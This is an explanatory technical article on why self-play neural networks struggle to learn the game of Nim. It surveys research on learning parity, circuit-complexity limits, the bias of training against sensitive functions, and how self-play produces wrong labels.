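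Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ units, more than enough to represent any of the parities. Accuracy fell as $d$ increased, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The LessWrong forum post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* compares learning parity to hunting for treasure with a device that says "warmer" or "colder" but gives random answers on all but a tiny fraction of presses.

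### Learning from averages

The computer scientist Michael Kearns had proved a related result in 1998 for a broader class of methods called statistical-query algorithms. These use only averages of chosen quantities over all the examples, each given with a small error. One such average is how often the label matches the parity of bits 2, 5 and 7. They match half the time unless those three bits are exactly the secret subset. A guess that gets six bits out of seven right scores the same as one that gets them all wrong, so the learner can't improve a guess bit by bit.

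The gradient of the average error is a set of averages, so the result applies to training that relies on such averages. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that a learner that knows the subset contains $k$ of $n$ bits needs on the order of $n^k$ queries. In principle, though, about $k \log n$ examples are enough to identify the subset.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out two weaknesses in this explanation. First, the proof allows an adversary to choose the small errors in the answers, whereas errors in real gradients are random. Second, it only shows that every algorithm has trouble with some subset, not that any particular subset is hard. The full parity, in which every bit counts, is a single known function that could be built into an algorithm. The second weakness matters for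 Nim because the nim-sum is a fixed rule rather than a secret subset drawn anew for each training run.

Shoshani and Shamir prove that a fixed parity can also be hard to learn. They study networks with one hidden layer that start from Gaussian random weights, and they add random noise to the weights at each training step. For almost all settings of the weights, the gradient is exponentially small in $k$, the number of bits in the parity, so the noise outweighs it and the weights move at random. The network's correlation with the correct parity then stays below $e^{-k/18}$ with high probability. Training fails even though a network of this type needs only $k+1$ hidden units to compute the parity exactly.

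The theorem covers only one simple measure of error for these networks, and not ordinary training on random batches. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parity is hard for an extremely broad class of networks.

### Solving the same problem with algebra

Parity is easy for a program that treats each example as an equation. Suppose there are three bits, and let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ be 1 for the bits in the secret subset and 0 for the others. Three examples might be 110 with an odd label, 011 with an odd label, and 111 with an even label. Counting modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, they give

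$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $s_3 = 1$. The second then gives $s_2 = 0$ and the first gives $s_1 = 1$, so the label is the parity of the first and third bits. This is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. It needs about $d$ random examples for $d$ bits. With ten extra examples, such as 40 examples for 30 bits, the chance that the answer is still undetermined is only about one in a thousand.

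The examples therefore contain plenty of information, but gradient descent uses it poorly. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) shows that noisy gradient descent can't learn parities in a polynomial number of steps, although other methods recover the subset exactly. The elimination method needs correct labels, however, and wrong labels make the problem much harder for every known method.

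Nim's losing positions have a similar structure. A seven-heap position takes 21 binary digits to write down, and it is losing if each of the four columns has a parity of zero. These four conditions leave 17 digits free. Combining two losing positions heap by heap with XOR gives another set of heaps with a nim-sum of zero, so 17 suitably chosen losing positions are enough to generate all the rest. These can be simple, such as two heaps of one counter with every other heap empty. But a program would have to be set up to look for this structure, and that would already give it most of the solution.

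### When gradient descent does learn parity

Networks can learn a parity that depends on only a few bits. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on the parity of $k$ secret bits out of $n$, where $k$ was two, three or four and $n$ was 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, each setup reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, which is close to the limit for statistical-query methods.

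The error typically stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that no run finished much earlier than usual, as some would if the networks were searching at random. They show that the weights on the right bits grow steadily while the error is still near chance. A flat accuracy curve, like the one for seven-heap Nim, can therefore hide progress.

Learning can be very fast when there are only two secret bits. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, prove that a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can find both bits in a single gradient step. Their network has two attention heads. Each learns which bit to look at, and the output multiplies their results. The design therefore supplies the rule for combining the bits, and training only has to locate them.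 The step uses the exact average over all possible inputs, although they give a separate bound for a finite number of examples.

Biased inputs also help. Suppose that each of three bits is 1 with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. If the first bit is 1, the parity is odd whenever the other two bits are equal, which happens with probability 9/16 + 1/16 = 62.5%. Each bit therefore carries some information about the parity, and gradient descent can use it. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary networks of moderate size can learn parities from slightly biased data. When every bit has the same bias, the advantage shrinks quickly as the number of bits grows. With seven bits at this bias, knowing one bit raises the chance of guessing the parity correctly only from 50.4% to 50.8%.

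Another approach is to train on intermediate steps. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) reports that transformers need exponentially fewer examples when the training data include the intermediate results as well as the final parity. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), the training program removed the written steps one at a time while a transformer learned the parity of 9 secret bits out of 20. By the end, the transformer selected the right bits without the written steps.

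*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) has the network produce its own intermediate steps. The network first learns the parity of a short string, saves its internal summary as an extra input, and then learns to combine that summary with the next bit, so each stage is a parity of only two inputs. This method did substantially better than a curriculum without the saved summaries. An older experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also found that intermediate steps help. Networks had to say whether a set of images contained an odd or even number of lines with a certain slope. Those also trained on the slope of each line learned much faster than those trained only on the final answer, and the gap grew with the number of images.

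The initial weights can also matter. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a network with one hidden layer can learn the full parity efficiently if every weight in that layer starts at exactly +1 or −1, but not if the weights start from a normal distribution. If the input bits are also written as +1 and −1, the weighted sum in a hidden unit with ±1 weights depends only on how many inputs differ from their weights. Whether this count is odd or even gives the parity of the input, apart from a possible flip that is fixed for each unit. The hidden layer therefore already contains the answer, and the output layer only has to extract it. When the weights are random and vary in size, the sum also depends on which inputs differ in sign from their weights, so it no longer gives a clean count.

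In further tests on 50-bit strings, networks with three hidden layers still learned something when small random deviations were added to the ±1 starting weights, but larger deviations prevented learning. The networks also failed to learn when their starting weights were chosen at random from −2, −1, 1 and 2. The ±1 start seems to be a special case, and it helps only when all or nearly all of the bits count toward the parity.

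### Seven heaps in binary and in unary

A seven-heap board written in binary takes 21 bits. The 1s digit of the nim-sum is the parity of seven of those bits, because every heap can have a 1 in that column. The 2s digit is the parity of six bits, the 4s digit of five and the 8s digit of three. These parities are all short. Zhou and Riis's networks learned the parity of seven bits from correct labels, and Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma, in *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, trained a network with one hidden layer on the parity of 12.

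Finding the right seven bits among 21 is harder than computing the parity of seven bits on their own, and Barak and colleagues stopped at four. The theory isn't much help at this size. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a 2023 conjecture that standard fully connected networks need on the order of $d^{k-1}$ training steps to learn the parity of $k$ secret bits out of $d$. For seven bits out of 21, this is about 86 million steps, yet a program could simply try all 116,280 possible choices of seven bits. The formula describes how the difficulty grows with $d$ when $k$ is fixed, not how many steps a particular small board would take.

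In the unary input that the program actually received, the 1s digit is the parity of 49 cells, one for each counter. Abbe and colleagues found that most starting weights fail at about this length, but their experiments used random strings, and Nim positions are far from random. Of the $2^{49}$ (about 560 trillion) strings of 49 bits, only 645,120 are Nim positions.

The structure of these positions allows the parity to be computed over fewer bits than the board has cells. If the program always clears a heap's cells from the same end, a heap of five out of a possible nine appears as 111110000. The 1s digit of the heap's size in binary is the first cell minus the second plus the third, and so on. Here that gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and the result is 1 for every odd heap and 0 for every even one. The 2s digit is the second cell minus the fourth plus the sixth, and so on. The 4s digit is the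 fourth cell minus the eighth plus the twelfth, and the 8s digit is the eighth cell. One layer of a network could therefore convert the whole board to binary using only the weights 1, −1 and 0, which would leave parities of at most seven bits.

Thornton similarly found that giving each possible value its own input can make some statistically neutral problems learnable, though not four-bit parity. In Nim, training still has to discover the alternating weights. Each heap has equally many odd and even possible sizes, so if all positions are equally likely, hiding any one heap leaves the 1s digit equally likely to be 0 or 1. A network that handles six heaps correctly therefore has no advantage in predicting that digit until it also handles the seventh. The LSTM could also compute the 1s digit by flipping one stored bit at every counter, but for the higher digits it would have to keep a separate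 count for each heap.

Self-play makes the task easier in one respect, because most heaps are empty near the end of every game and the nim-sum then involves only the two or three that are left. A network could learn these short parities first and build up to longer ones, as in a curriculum. Zhou and Riis accept that self-play might work like this, but argue that wrong labels hinder this learning.

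The theorems explain why Nim should become very hard for gradient descent as the number of heaps grows, but they don't predict failure at seven heaps. For a secret subset of seven bits, the bound on the gradient's variance is $G^2/128$, and a batch of a few hundred examples is enough to detect a signal of that size. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem for fixed parities applies only to much longer inputs. For a network with 128 hidden units, starting weights and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1,000 training steps, its conditions hold for the full parity only above about 1,100 bits.

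The seven-heap networks also had a harder task than learning seven-bit parity from clean examples. They were not given the digits of the nim-sum. A correct "winning" label only means that at least one of the four digits is 1, without showing which. The labels in self-play could also be wrong, because they came from games between players that often chose the wrong move.

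## What the network could compute and what it learns instead

A network can fail at Nim because no setting of its weights computes the nim-sum, because training doesn't find such a setting, or because the weights it finds work only on familiar positions. These possibilities are easy to confuse. Researchers have proved that some kinds of network can't compute parity, but this doesn't explain the failure on seven heaps, because the LSTM that Zhou and Riis trained isn't one of those networks.

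### A theorem about shallow networks

Riis proves that a restricted kind of network can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. All signals in these networks are 0 or 1, and each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A unit may also read an input in reverse, so that a 0 adds to the sum and a 1 doesn't. The number of layers and the short list of allowed weights and thresholds, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, stay the same for every board size. The number of units may grow, but only polynomially with the length of the input.

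The proof relies on a simple fact: whenever a unit is on, a few of its active inputs would be enough to switch it on. Suppose the highest allowed threshold is 3. Every input that contributes anything adds at least 1, so some group of at most three active inputs is enough to reach the threshold. The unit therefore behaves like a list of such groups, and it is on when all the inputs in at least one group are active. For a unit with 100 inputs, the list has at most 166,750 groups, and this maximum grows roughly as the cube of the number of inputs.

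Replacing every unit with its list turns the network into a circuit of AND gates (all the inputs in a group) and OR gates (at least one group). The circuit has a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, so it belongs to the class AC⁰. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't compute parity on inputs of every length. One proof fixes most of the input bits at random. The circuit then typically depends on only a few of the remaining bits, while the parity still depends on all of them. Choosing a move in Nim can require the parity of any number of bits, so these networks can't always choose correctly. The proof assistant Lean has checked Riis's argument, taking the 1980s result as given.

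The limit on thresholds is needed because, without it, a single hidden layer of $k$ units can compute the parity of $k$ bits. One unit switches on if at least one bit is 1, another if at least two are, and so on up to $k$. The output adds these signals with alternating signs. If three bits are 1, three units are on and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four bits are 1, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Because the thresholds run up to $k$, they exceed any fixed limit once the input is long enough.

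Ordinary networks have no such limit, and Riis says that the theorem doesn't cover standard floating-point networks, including the ones in the same paper's experiments. The theorem also concerns boards that grow without bound, so it doesn't rule out perfect play on any particular board. It doesn't determine what training can achieve in practice either, because an ordinary network may be able to learn a function outside AC⁰, and training may have difficulty finding one inside it. Riis uses the theorem mainly to motivate three remedies, which give the network extra information or more steps, and leaves the cause of ordinary training failures to separate experiments.

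### Networks that do compute the nim-sum

The theorem covers a recurrent network only if the number of steps has a fixed limit. An LSTM takes one step per input item, so it takes more steps on larger boards, and it needs to store only one bit to track parity.

The nim-sum of the seven-heap board takes eight bits of memory. Four hold the number of counters read so far in the current heap, and four hold the running nim-sum. Each new counter raises the count by one, and whichever binary digits change in the count also flip in the nim-sum. At the end of a heap, the count goes back to zero. Suppose the nim-sum so far is 5 (0101) and the next heap has three counters:

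| Counter read | Count | Digits that change | Running nim-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0000 | | 0101 |
| first | 0001 | last | 0100 |
| second | 0010 | last two | 0111 |
| third | 0011 | last | 0110 |

The result is 6, which is 5 ⊕ 3.

To choose a move, the network also needs to know, for each heap, its size and the nim-sum of the other heaps, which is the size the heap should become. This takes at most 56 bits for seven heaps, so the LSTM's 128 units are enough. The output layer can then find a winning move with simple arithmetic. If $d$ is a heap's size minus the nim-sum of the other heaps, the layer can score taking $k$ counters from that heap as $kd - k^2/2$. When $d$ is positive, the heap's highest-scoring move is to take exactly $d$ counters, which wins. All moves in heaps where $d$ is zero or negative have negative scores, so the highest-scoring move on the board is a winning one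 whenever one exists.

Networks without recurrence can play Nim too, at least on a board of fixed size. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, write down every weight of a network for three heaps of up to seven counters. The model could run code while it worked, but it didn't train the network on any games. The main building block is the identity

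$$a \oplus b = \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

for two bits $a$ and $b$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If both bits are 1, this gives 2 − 2 = 0.

The network applies the identity twice to get the nim-sum of the three heaps, and once more to find the size each heap should become. It then scores 24 candidate moves, one for each heap and each new size from 0 to 7. Legal moves that reach the right size score highest, followed by other legal moves and then illegal ones. The network has 4,323 weights. Garrido Merchán checked it on all 512 positions against a separately written solver. It won from each of the 448 winning positions against every possible sequence of replies, and the other 64 positions have no winning move.

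This design would need more layers as the number of heaps grows. If the network combines heaps in pairs, seven heaps need three rounds of XOR and a thousand need ten. This is consistent with Riis's theorem, which restricts only networks whose depth stays fixed.

A simple formula doesn't always lead to a small network. Wythoff's game is two-heap Nim, except that a player may also take the same number of counters from both heaps. A position is losing if its heap sizes are $n\varphi$ and $n\varphi^2$, both rounded down, for some whole number $n$, where $\varphi \approx 1.618$ is the golden ratio. Garrido Merchán argues that no network of fixed size can compute this for every $n$, because $\varphi$ is irrational. The network for Wythoff's game had to store answers one by one, with 57 entries for 64 positions, while the Nim network stored none.

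Zhou and Riis suggest transformers as another possible design for Nim. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Michael Hahn proved that transformers can't compute parity on every length if each attention head looks at only one position. But Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises parity perfectly using ordinary soft attention, which averages over many positions. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity and that two can be enough. They also gave a four-layer construction that drops several unrealistic assumptions of earlier constructions, such as position codes that depend on the input's total length.

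### "Representational bottleneck"

Zhou and Riis attribute the failure on Nim to a "representational bottleneck", which they describe as the difficulty generic networks have in learning "abstract, non-associative functions like parity". A representational limit normally means that no setting of the weights would work. That isn't true of their LSTM, which they say they chose because an LSTM can in theory compute parity. Their results show that training didn't produce a usable representation of the nim-sum, which is a failure of learning. Riis's later paper treats what a network can represent and what it learns as separate questions.

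"Non-associative" is also misleading, because XOR is associative in the mathematical sense. A network can combine the heaps in any grouping and get the same result. For example, (5 ⊕ 3) ⊕ 6 and 5 ⊕ (3 ⊕ 6) are both 0. Zhou and Riis are referring to learning by association, which doesn't work for parity because no part of the input is correlated with the result.

### The bias against sensitive functions

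Training often favors functions whose output rarely changes when a single input bit flips. The usual measure is average sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own, averaged over all inputs. The table compares some functions of 80 bits, enough to write 20 heaps of up to 15 counters in binary.

| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Value of the first bit | 1 |
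| Majority of the bits | about 7 |
| Whether a 20-heap Nim position is winning | 10 |
| One digit of the nim-sum | 20 |
| Parity of all 80 bits | 80 |

Nim's average sensitivity is low because most positions are winning and stay winning after a bit flip. One position in 16 is losing, and any of the 80 flips makes it winning. Another four in 16 have a nim-sum with a single 1, and each becomes losing after any of 20 flips. The average is therefore 80/16 + (4 × 20)/16 = 10. Always answering "winning" has a sensitivity of zero and is right for 15 positions out of 16, so a learner that avoids sensitive functions can be right most of the time without computing the nim-sum. But if half of the positions are losing, as in well-played games, the average rises to about 43. Self-play therefore tends to produce the positions where the correct answer is most sensitive.

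*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives a reason for the bias. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function of a long input, even a tiny random change to its weights is likely to alter many of its outputs. Weight settings that work are therefore isolated, and gradient descent has trouble finding them. When they trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became more fragile as the strings got longer. The solutions for majority were far less fragile, and their fragility hardly changed with length.

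They also trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, using only 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. When the trained networks labeled the remaining strings, the resulting function was less sensitive than the real one, and the effect was stronger with fewer training strings. A transformer trained on a small share of a Nim board's positions would probably err in the same direction, treating similar positions as having the same result.

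Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns very long inputs, and it describes the good weight settings rather than how training proceeds. It applies only to transformers, and Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks, like the one Zhou and Riis used, fit parity easily.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this difference in more than 200,000 training runs. The networks had to add a string of up to 30 numbers modulo $m$, which is parity when $m$ is 2. When the training data gave only the final answer, six-layer transformers failed on all but the smallest problems. One-layer recurrent networks, including LSTMs, learned much larger ones from far fewer examples. A recurrent network has to update its memory as it reads, which favors learning a step that it can repeat.

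But these conditions were easier than those in Nim. The labels were correct, and the network had to learn one sum rather than whether any of four parities was odd. Ebrahimi and colleagues also counted a problem as learned if at least one of 15 combinations of learning rate and random seed succeeded.

A network can fail to learn Nim even when it is trained on correct labels. Riis trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on 20-heap positions in binary, using 800,000 examples labelled with all the winning moves. When it saw only the current position, it chose a winning move in about 8% of test cases. A player who guessed one of the 15 possible nonzero nim-sums and moved accordingly would be right about 6.7% of the time, so the network had learned very little.

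The network was probably large enough. Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of 20 bits, which the alternating method above computes with 20 units, so all four digits take 80. The training data is a more likely problem, because nearly all the heaps in random 20-heap positions are nonempty, which left few easy cases to learn from. This was one run with one random seed, and other training settings might do better.

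### Memorising positions and finding the rule later

A network can also do well on its training data by memorising it. The LSTM layer in Zhou and Riis's program has about 67,000 weights if it reads one number at a time. That is 17 weights per position on the five-heap board but only one weight for nearly ten positions on the seven-heap board, so memorising is realistic only on the smaller board.

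The five-heap policy network behaved as if it had partly memorised the game. It gave a probability close to 1 to the correct opening move, which takes the whole heap of nine. If the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of seven, the position becomes [1,3,5,5,9], and the correct reply is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The network gave an equally high probability to taking eight, which loses. A network that had learned the rule should find the correct move in both positions. Zhou and Riis likewise suspect that the seven-heap network memorised results from positions it saw often.

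Sometimes a network memorises its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI named this delay "grokking" in 2022, after training small transformers on part of a table of modular arithmetic. On division modulo 97, a network got nearly all its training examples right within about a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the rest of the table. Other researchers have since observed the same delay on parities of a few bits. A common explanation is that a rule needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so a penalty on large weights gradually moves the network towards the rule.

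A network can improve suddenly without grokking. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on the parity of 25 bits, drawing new random strings throughout from the 33 million possible ones. The error stayed high for a long time and then fell abruptly when the networks found the solution, just as they became much more sensitive to small changes in their weights. Because the strings kept changing, the networks weren't first memorising a fixed set of examples, as they would in grokking.

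The seven-heap training run looks a little like the early phase of grokking, since the networks fitted their targets better and better while their knowledge of Nim stayed close to chance. Longer training might therefore have helped, but the delayed learning of modular arithmetic in Power and colleagues' experiments is weak evidence that the Nim program would eventually have recovered. Their examples were fixed and the answers were correct, so the arithmetic rule fitted the training data perfectly. In self-play the examples keep changing, and if some of the labels are wrong, even the exact nim-sum rule can't fit all of them.

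### Longer strings and larger boards

A person who knows the nim-sum can play correctly on a board of any size, but networks that have learned parity on short strings often fail on longer ones. Hahn and Rofin's theorem helps explain why. If a transformer's weights differ even slightly from an exact solution, its errors become serious once the input is long enough. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that their transformers learned a separate method for each length, so examples of one length did little to improve performance on another and sometimes reduced it. Their recurrent networks used the same method for all lengths.

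Adding recurrence to a transformer can greatly improve its accuracy on parity. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, built a transformer that feeds its final output for each item into its processing of the next one. They trained it on the parity of strings of 3 to 40 bits. Two versions then got every 256-bit test string right with all three random seeds, while a standard transformer of the same depth scored 50%. Removing the feedback reduced accuracy to chance.

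These networks saw about a million training strings, while gradient descent would need roughly a billion to detect a signal from a randomly chosen parity of 30 bits. The short strings in the training set probably explain much of this difference. A network can learn to flip a stored bit from strings of three or four bits, where the signal is strong, and recurrence lets it reuse that step on longer strings. Nim endgames could give an LSTM similarly short examples to learn from.

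A recurrent network doesn't necessarily learn an exact rule. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that recurrence substantially extends the range of lengths on which networks can track a changing state, but that accuracy still approaches chance on much longer sequences. Small errors in a network's memory could cause this decline, since one wrong flip reverses the parity from then on. The best results also required inputs that represent each operation as a single symbol.

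Zhou and Riis don't report whether a network trained on one Nim board could play on a larger one. Their policy network would need changes to do so, because it has one output for each possible move and larger boards have more moves. The LSTM layer and the value output don't depend on board size, so a researcher could train them on five heaps and test the resulting evaluations on seven. A network that had learned to compute the nim-sum would still distinguish winning positions from losing ones, while one that had memorised the five-heap board would probably do little better than chance.

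## Wrong labels made by self-play

Because the value network trains on who won each game, one bad move can put the wrong label on every position that came before it. Zhou and Riis see these wrong labels as an obstacle to learning parity, in addition to the weak gradient. Their evidence comes from errors placed at random, which differ in several ways from those made in self-play.

### How a result becomes a label

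In a self-play game on heaps of 1, 3 and 5, the same network plays both sides, A and B. Each position's label is the final result for the player about to move there.

| Position | To move | Move | Correct label | Label from the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,5] | A | takes three from the 5 | win | **loss** |
| [1,3,2] | B | takes one from the 3 | loss | **win** |
| [1,2,2] | A | takes one from a heap of 2 | win | **loss** |
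| [1,1,2] | B | takes the heap of 2 | win | win |
| [1,1,0] | A | takes a heap of 1 | loss | loss |
| [0,1,0] | B | takes the last counter | win | win |

A's only mistake is the third move. Taking the single counter would have won by leaving two equal heaps. This mistake makes the first three labels wrong, including the label for the opening position, where A played the only winning move.

A blunder is a move that turns a winning position into one that is winning for the opponent. Each blunder changes which player would win with perfect play, and no other move does. A position's label is therefore wrong exactly when an odd number of blunders follow, counting the move made in that position. If B had answered A's blunder with another, by taking a heap of 1, and A had then won, only the fourth label would have been wrong.

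At the start of training the moves are close to random, and the results of random games contain almost no information about Nim. If both players choose uniformly among the legal moves, each has exactly a 50% chance of winning from any position with a heap of two or more, regardless of who would win with perfect play. This is because the player who reduces the last such heap to one counter or none is equally likely to do either. Only single counters remain after that, so the rest of the game is forced, and whether that heap was left with one counter or none determines who takes the last counter. On the seven-heap board, all but 128 of the 645,120 positions have a heap of two or more. The first useful labels have to come from the tree search, which can find forced wins near the end of a game even when the networks are untrained.

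Riis gives a formula for how errors build up in a longer game. If $L$ independent events each flip the result with probability $\varepsilon$, the final result agrees with the correct one with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)^L}{2}$$

With 50 possible flips at 1% each, agreement is about 68%. A random seven-heap game lasts about 16 moves, so agreement would be 86% if each move had a 1% chance of a flip and 59% if it had a 5% chance.

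Riis offers this as an illustration, not a theorem about bad moves, because a bad move need not flip the result. In Nim, a player in a losing position can't flip the result, and a careless move in a winning position may still be a winning one. A mistake can also change which positions come up later and how long the game lasts. If the flips are correlated, they can cancel in pairs. That seems quite likely in self-play, since a player who misses a winning move faces an opponent with the same weaknesses.

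### Why the errors usually average out

AlphaZero's chess and Go games contained many blunders too, at least early in training. Zhou and Riis (2023) say in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* that wrong labels generally don't harm this kind of training, because repeated self-play gradually corrects them. Some noise may even help by keeping the program from settling too early on a mediocre way of playing.

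This is partly because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar positions, which in effect averages their labels. A chess player who is a queen ahead sometimes loses, but there are many such positions and most of them are winning. If each label is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 101 labels is right about 98% of the time.

In Nim, adding or removing one counter always changes the nim-sum, so every position one counter away from a losing position is winning. For example, [1,3,2] is losing, while [1,2,2] and [1,3,1] are winning. A network that averages over these neighbours will get [1,3,2] wrong even if every label is correct. It could also average repeated labels for the same position, but the seven-heap run probably produced only about 1.2 labels per possible position. Averaging over all positions with a nim-sum of zero would work very well,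 but to group positions that way the network would need to have already learned to tell which positions have a nim-sum of zero, which is the solution to the game.

### The simulated curriculum

Zhou and Riis wanted to know how many wrong labels a network can be trained on and still learn parity. They used a simulation because the results of real self-play depend on too many other things, such as chance and the choice of settings.

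The network was a single-layer LSTM trained to compute the parity of a string. The strings were 20 to 100 items long and had varying numbers of blanks, so every batch contained both easy and hard cases. Zhou and Riis call this a latent curriculum, and chose it because Nim positions also empty out as a game goes on. Such variety can determine whether a network learns parity. In an exercise that OpenAI proposed, an LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings of length 50, but succeeded when the lengths varied from 1 to 50.

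Zhou and Riis then made a share $\rho$ of the labels wrong. To imitate a program that improves with training, they tied this share to the network's accuracy $x$:

$$\rho = \begin{cases} \rho_0 & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2\rho_0(1-x) & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A network that starts with 10% wrong labels thus gets 5% at 75% accuracy and none at 100%. Training lasted at most 7.5 million steps, with 128 strings in each batch. Zhou and Riis counted a network as successful if it scored more than 95% on test strings.

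The network still learned parity on inputs of length 20 when 45% of the labels were wrong at the start, but at length 100, an error rate above 5% could prevent it from learning. The seven-heap Nim board starts with 49 counters, which is between these two lengths.

In the 2026 version of their Nim paper, Zhou and Riis describe this result as a fall to random guessing, but the experiment showed only that the networks didn't pass 95%. Networks often learn parity in a sudden jump, so the failed runs may well have stayed near 50%, but the study didn't measure a fall to chance at any noise level.

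The 5% limit may reflect a task that the network could barely learn even with correct labels, so that a few wrong ones were enough to make it fail. Random errors at a rate $\rho$ shrink the correlation between the labels and the truth by a factor of $1 - 2\rho$, so averaging them out takes about $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many examples. That is only 23% more at 5%, but a hundred times as many at 45%. It would be odd for a network to cope with the larger increase and fail because of the smaller one, unless the longer task was already close to the limit of what it could learn. It probably was, since more of the ten runs at each length failed as the strings got longer, even with perfectly correct labels.

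### Learning parity with noise

Computer scientists study a simpler version of this problem, called learning parity with noise. The task is again to find a secret subset of $n$ bits from the parities of random strings, but each label is wrong with some fixed probability.

A single wrong label can make Gaussian elimination return the wrong subset. In the earlier three-bit example, the correct subset was the first and third bits. If 111 is wrongly labeled "odd", the same algebra gives only the second bit, which is wrong about whether each of the three bits belongs in the subset.

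Elimination is fragile because it adds equations together, and a sum is right only if an even number of its labels are wrong. Riis's formula therefore applies too. With 100 bits, each answer combines about 50 equations. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the answer is right only 50.3% of the time.

A program can still find the correct subset by testing every one, because the correct subset will match about 95% of the labels and the others about half. This needs few examples but takes around $2^n$ steps. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes two faster methods.

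Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published the first in 2003. It divides the bits into blocks and sorts the examples into groups that agree on the last block. Adding two examples from the same group turns that block into zeros. Repeating this with the other blocks leaves equations about a single secret bit, each the sum of only about $\sqrt{n}$ original examples. For 100 bits, that is 10 examples instead of 50. If 5% of the labels are wrong, each equation is then right about 67% of the time, and a majority vote over many equations determines the bit. But finding enough matches takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ examples and a similar amount of time.

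Lyubashevsky's 2005 method needs only slightly more than $n$ examples because it makes extra ones by adding random groups of the originals together. These extra examples are noisier, and the running time rises to $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. In September 2026, Kothari and colleagues still described these two results as the state of the art.

Cryptographers rely on the problem being hard, though nobody has proved that it is. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call its hardness a foundational assumption and try to give it stronger theoretical support. Shiu (2026), in *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise*, writes that this hardness underlies the security of HQC and Classic McEliece, two encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers.

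In November 2026 Anthropic announced a faster quantum attack on a family of problems related to learning parity with noise. The family includes some versions of learning with errors, a similar problem that uses larger numbers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the special algebraic structure of those versions. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, so the conjecture that learning parity with noise is hard still stands.

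The conjecture doesn't explain the 2023 results, because it is about how the difficulty grows and those instances are small. With 5% wrong labels, about one in 170 batches of 100 examples contains no errors. A program could keep drawing batches, solve each one as if all its labels were correct, and check the answer on fresh examples. It would usually succeed within about a thousand tries. For 20 bits, it could test all of the roughly one million subsets. The networks failed on a problem that a laptop can solve, so the failure comes from gradient descent.

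### How self-play noise differs

Labels from self-play aren't independent. Within a game they alternate between win and loss, so a 16-move game yields 16 labels but only one bit of information. The errors come in runs, like the three at the start of the example game. Correlated errors don't necessarily make a parity problem easier. *Hardness and Algorithms for Batch LPN under Dependent Noise* (Li, Mao and Zhou, 2025) studies examples that arrive in batches with correlated errors, and proves that several kinds of correlation keep the problem as hard as the standard one.

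The errors also depend on the position. The simulation used one error rate for all strings at a time, but in self-play the labels near the end of a game are mostly right and those near the opening can be close to random. This difference should help the learner, because the short parities it needs first have the most accurate labels. Zhou and Riis expect real self-play to be harder than their simulation, partly because its positions may not form such a neat curriculum, but they didn't test this.

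A more serious difference is that self-play errors can be systematic. After the third move of a training game, the program always plays the most visited move, so between updates it may well repeat the same blunder and produce the same wrong label. Riis points out that, for noisy results in general, repeating an observation with the same randomness adds no information.

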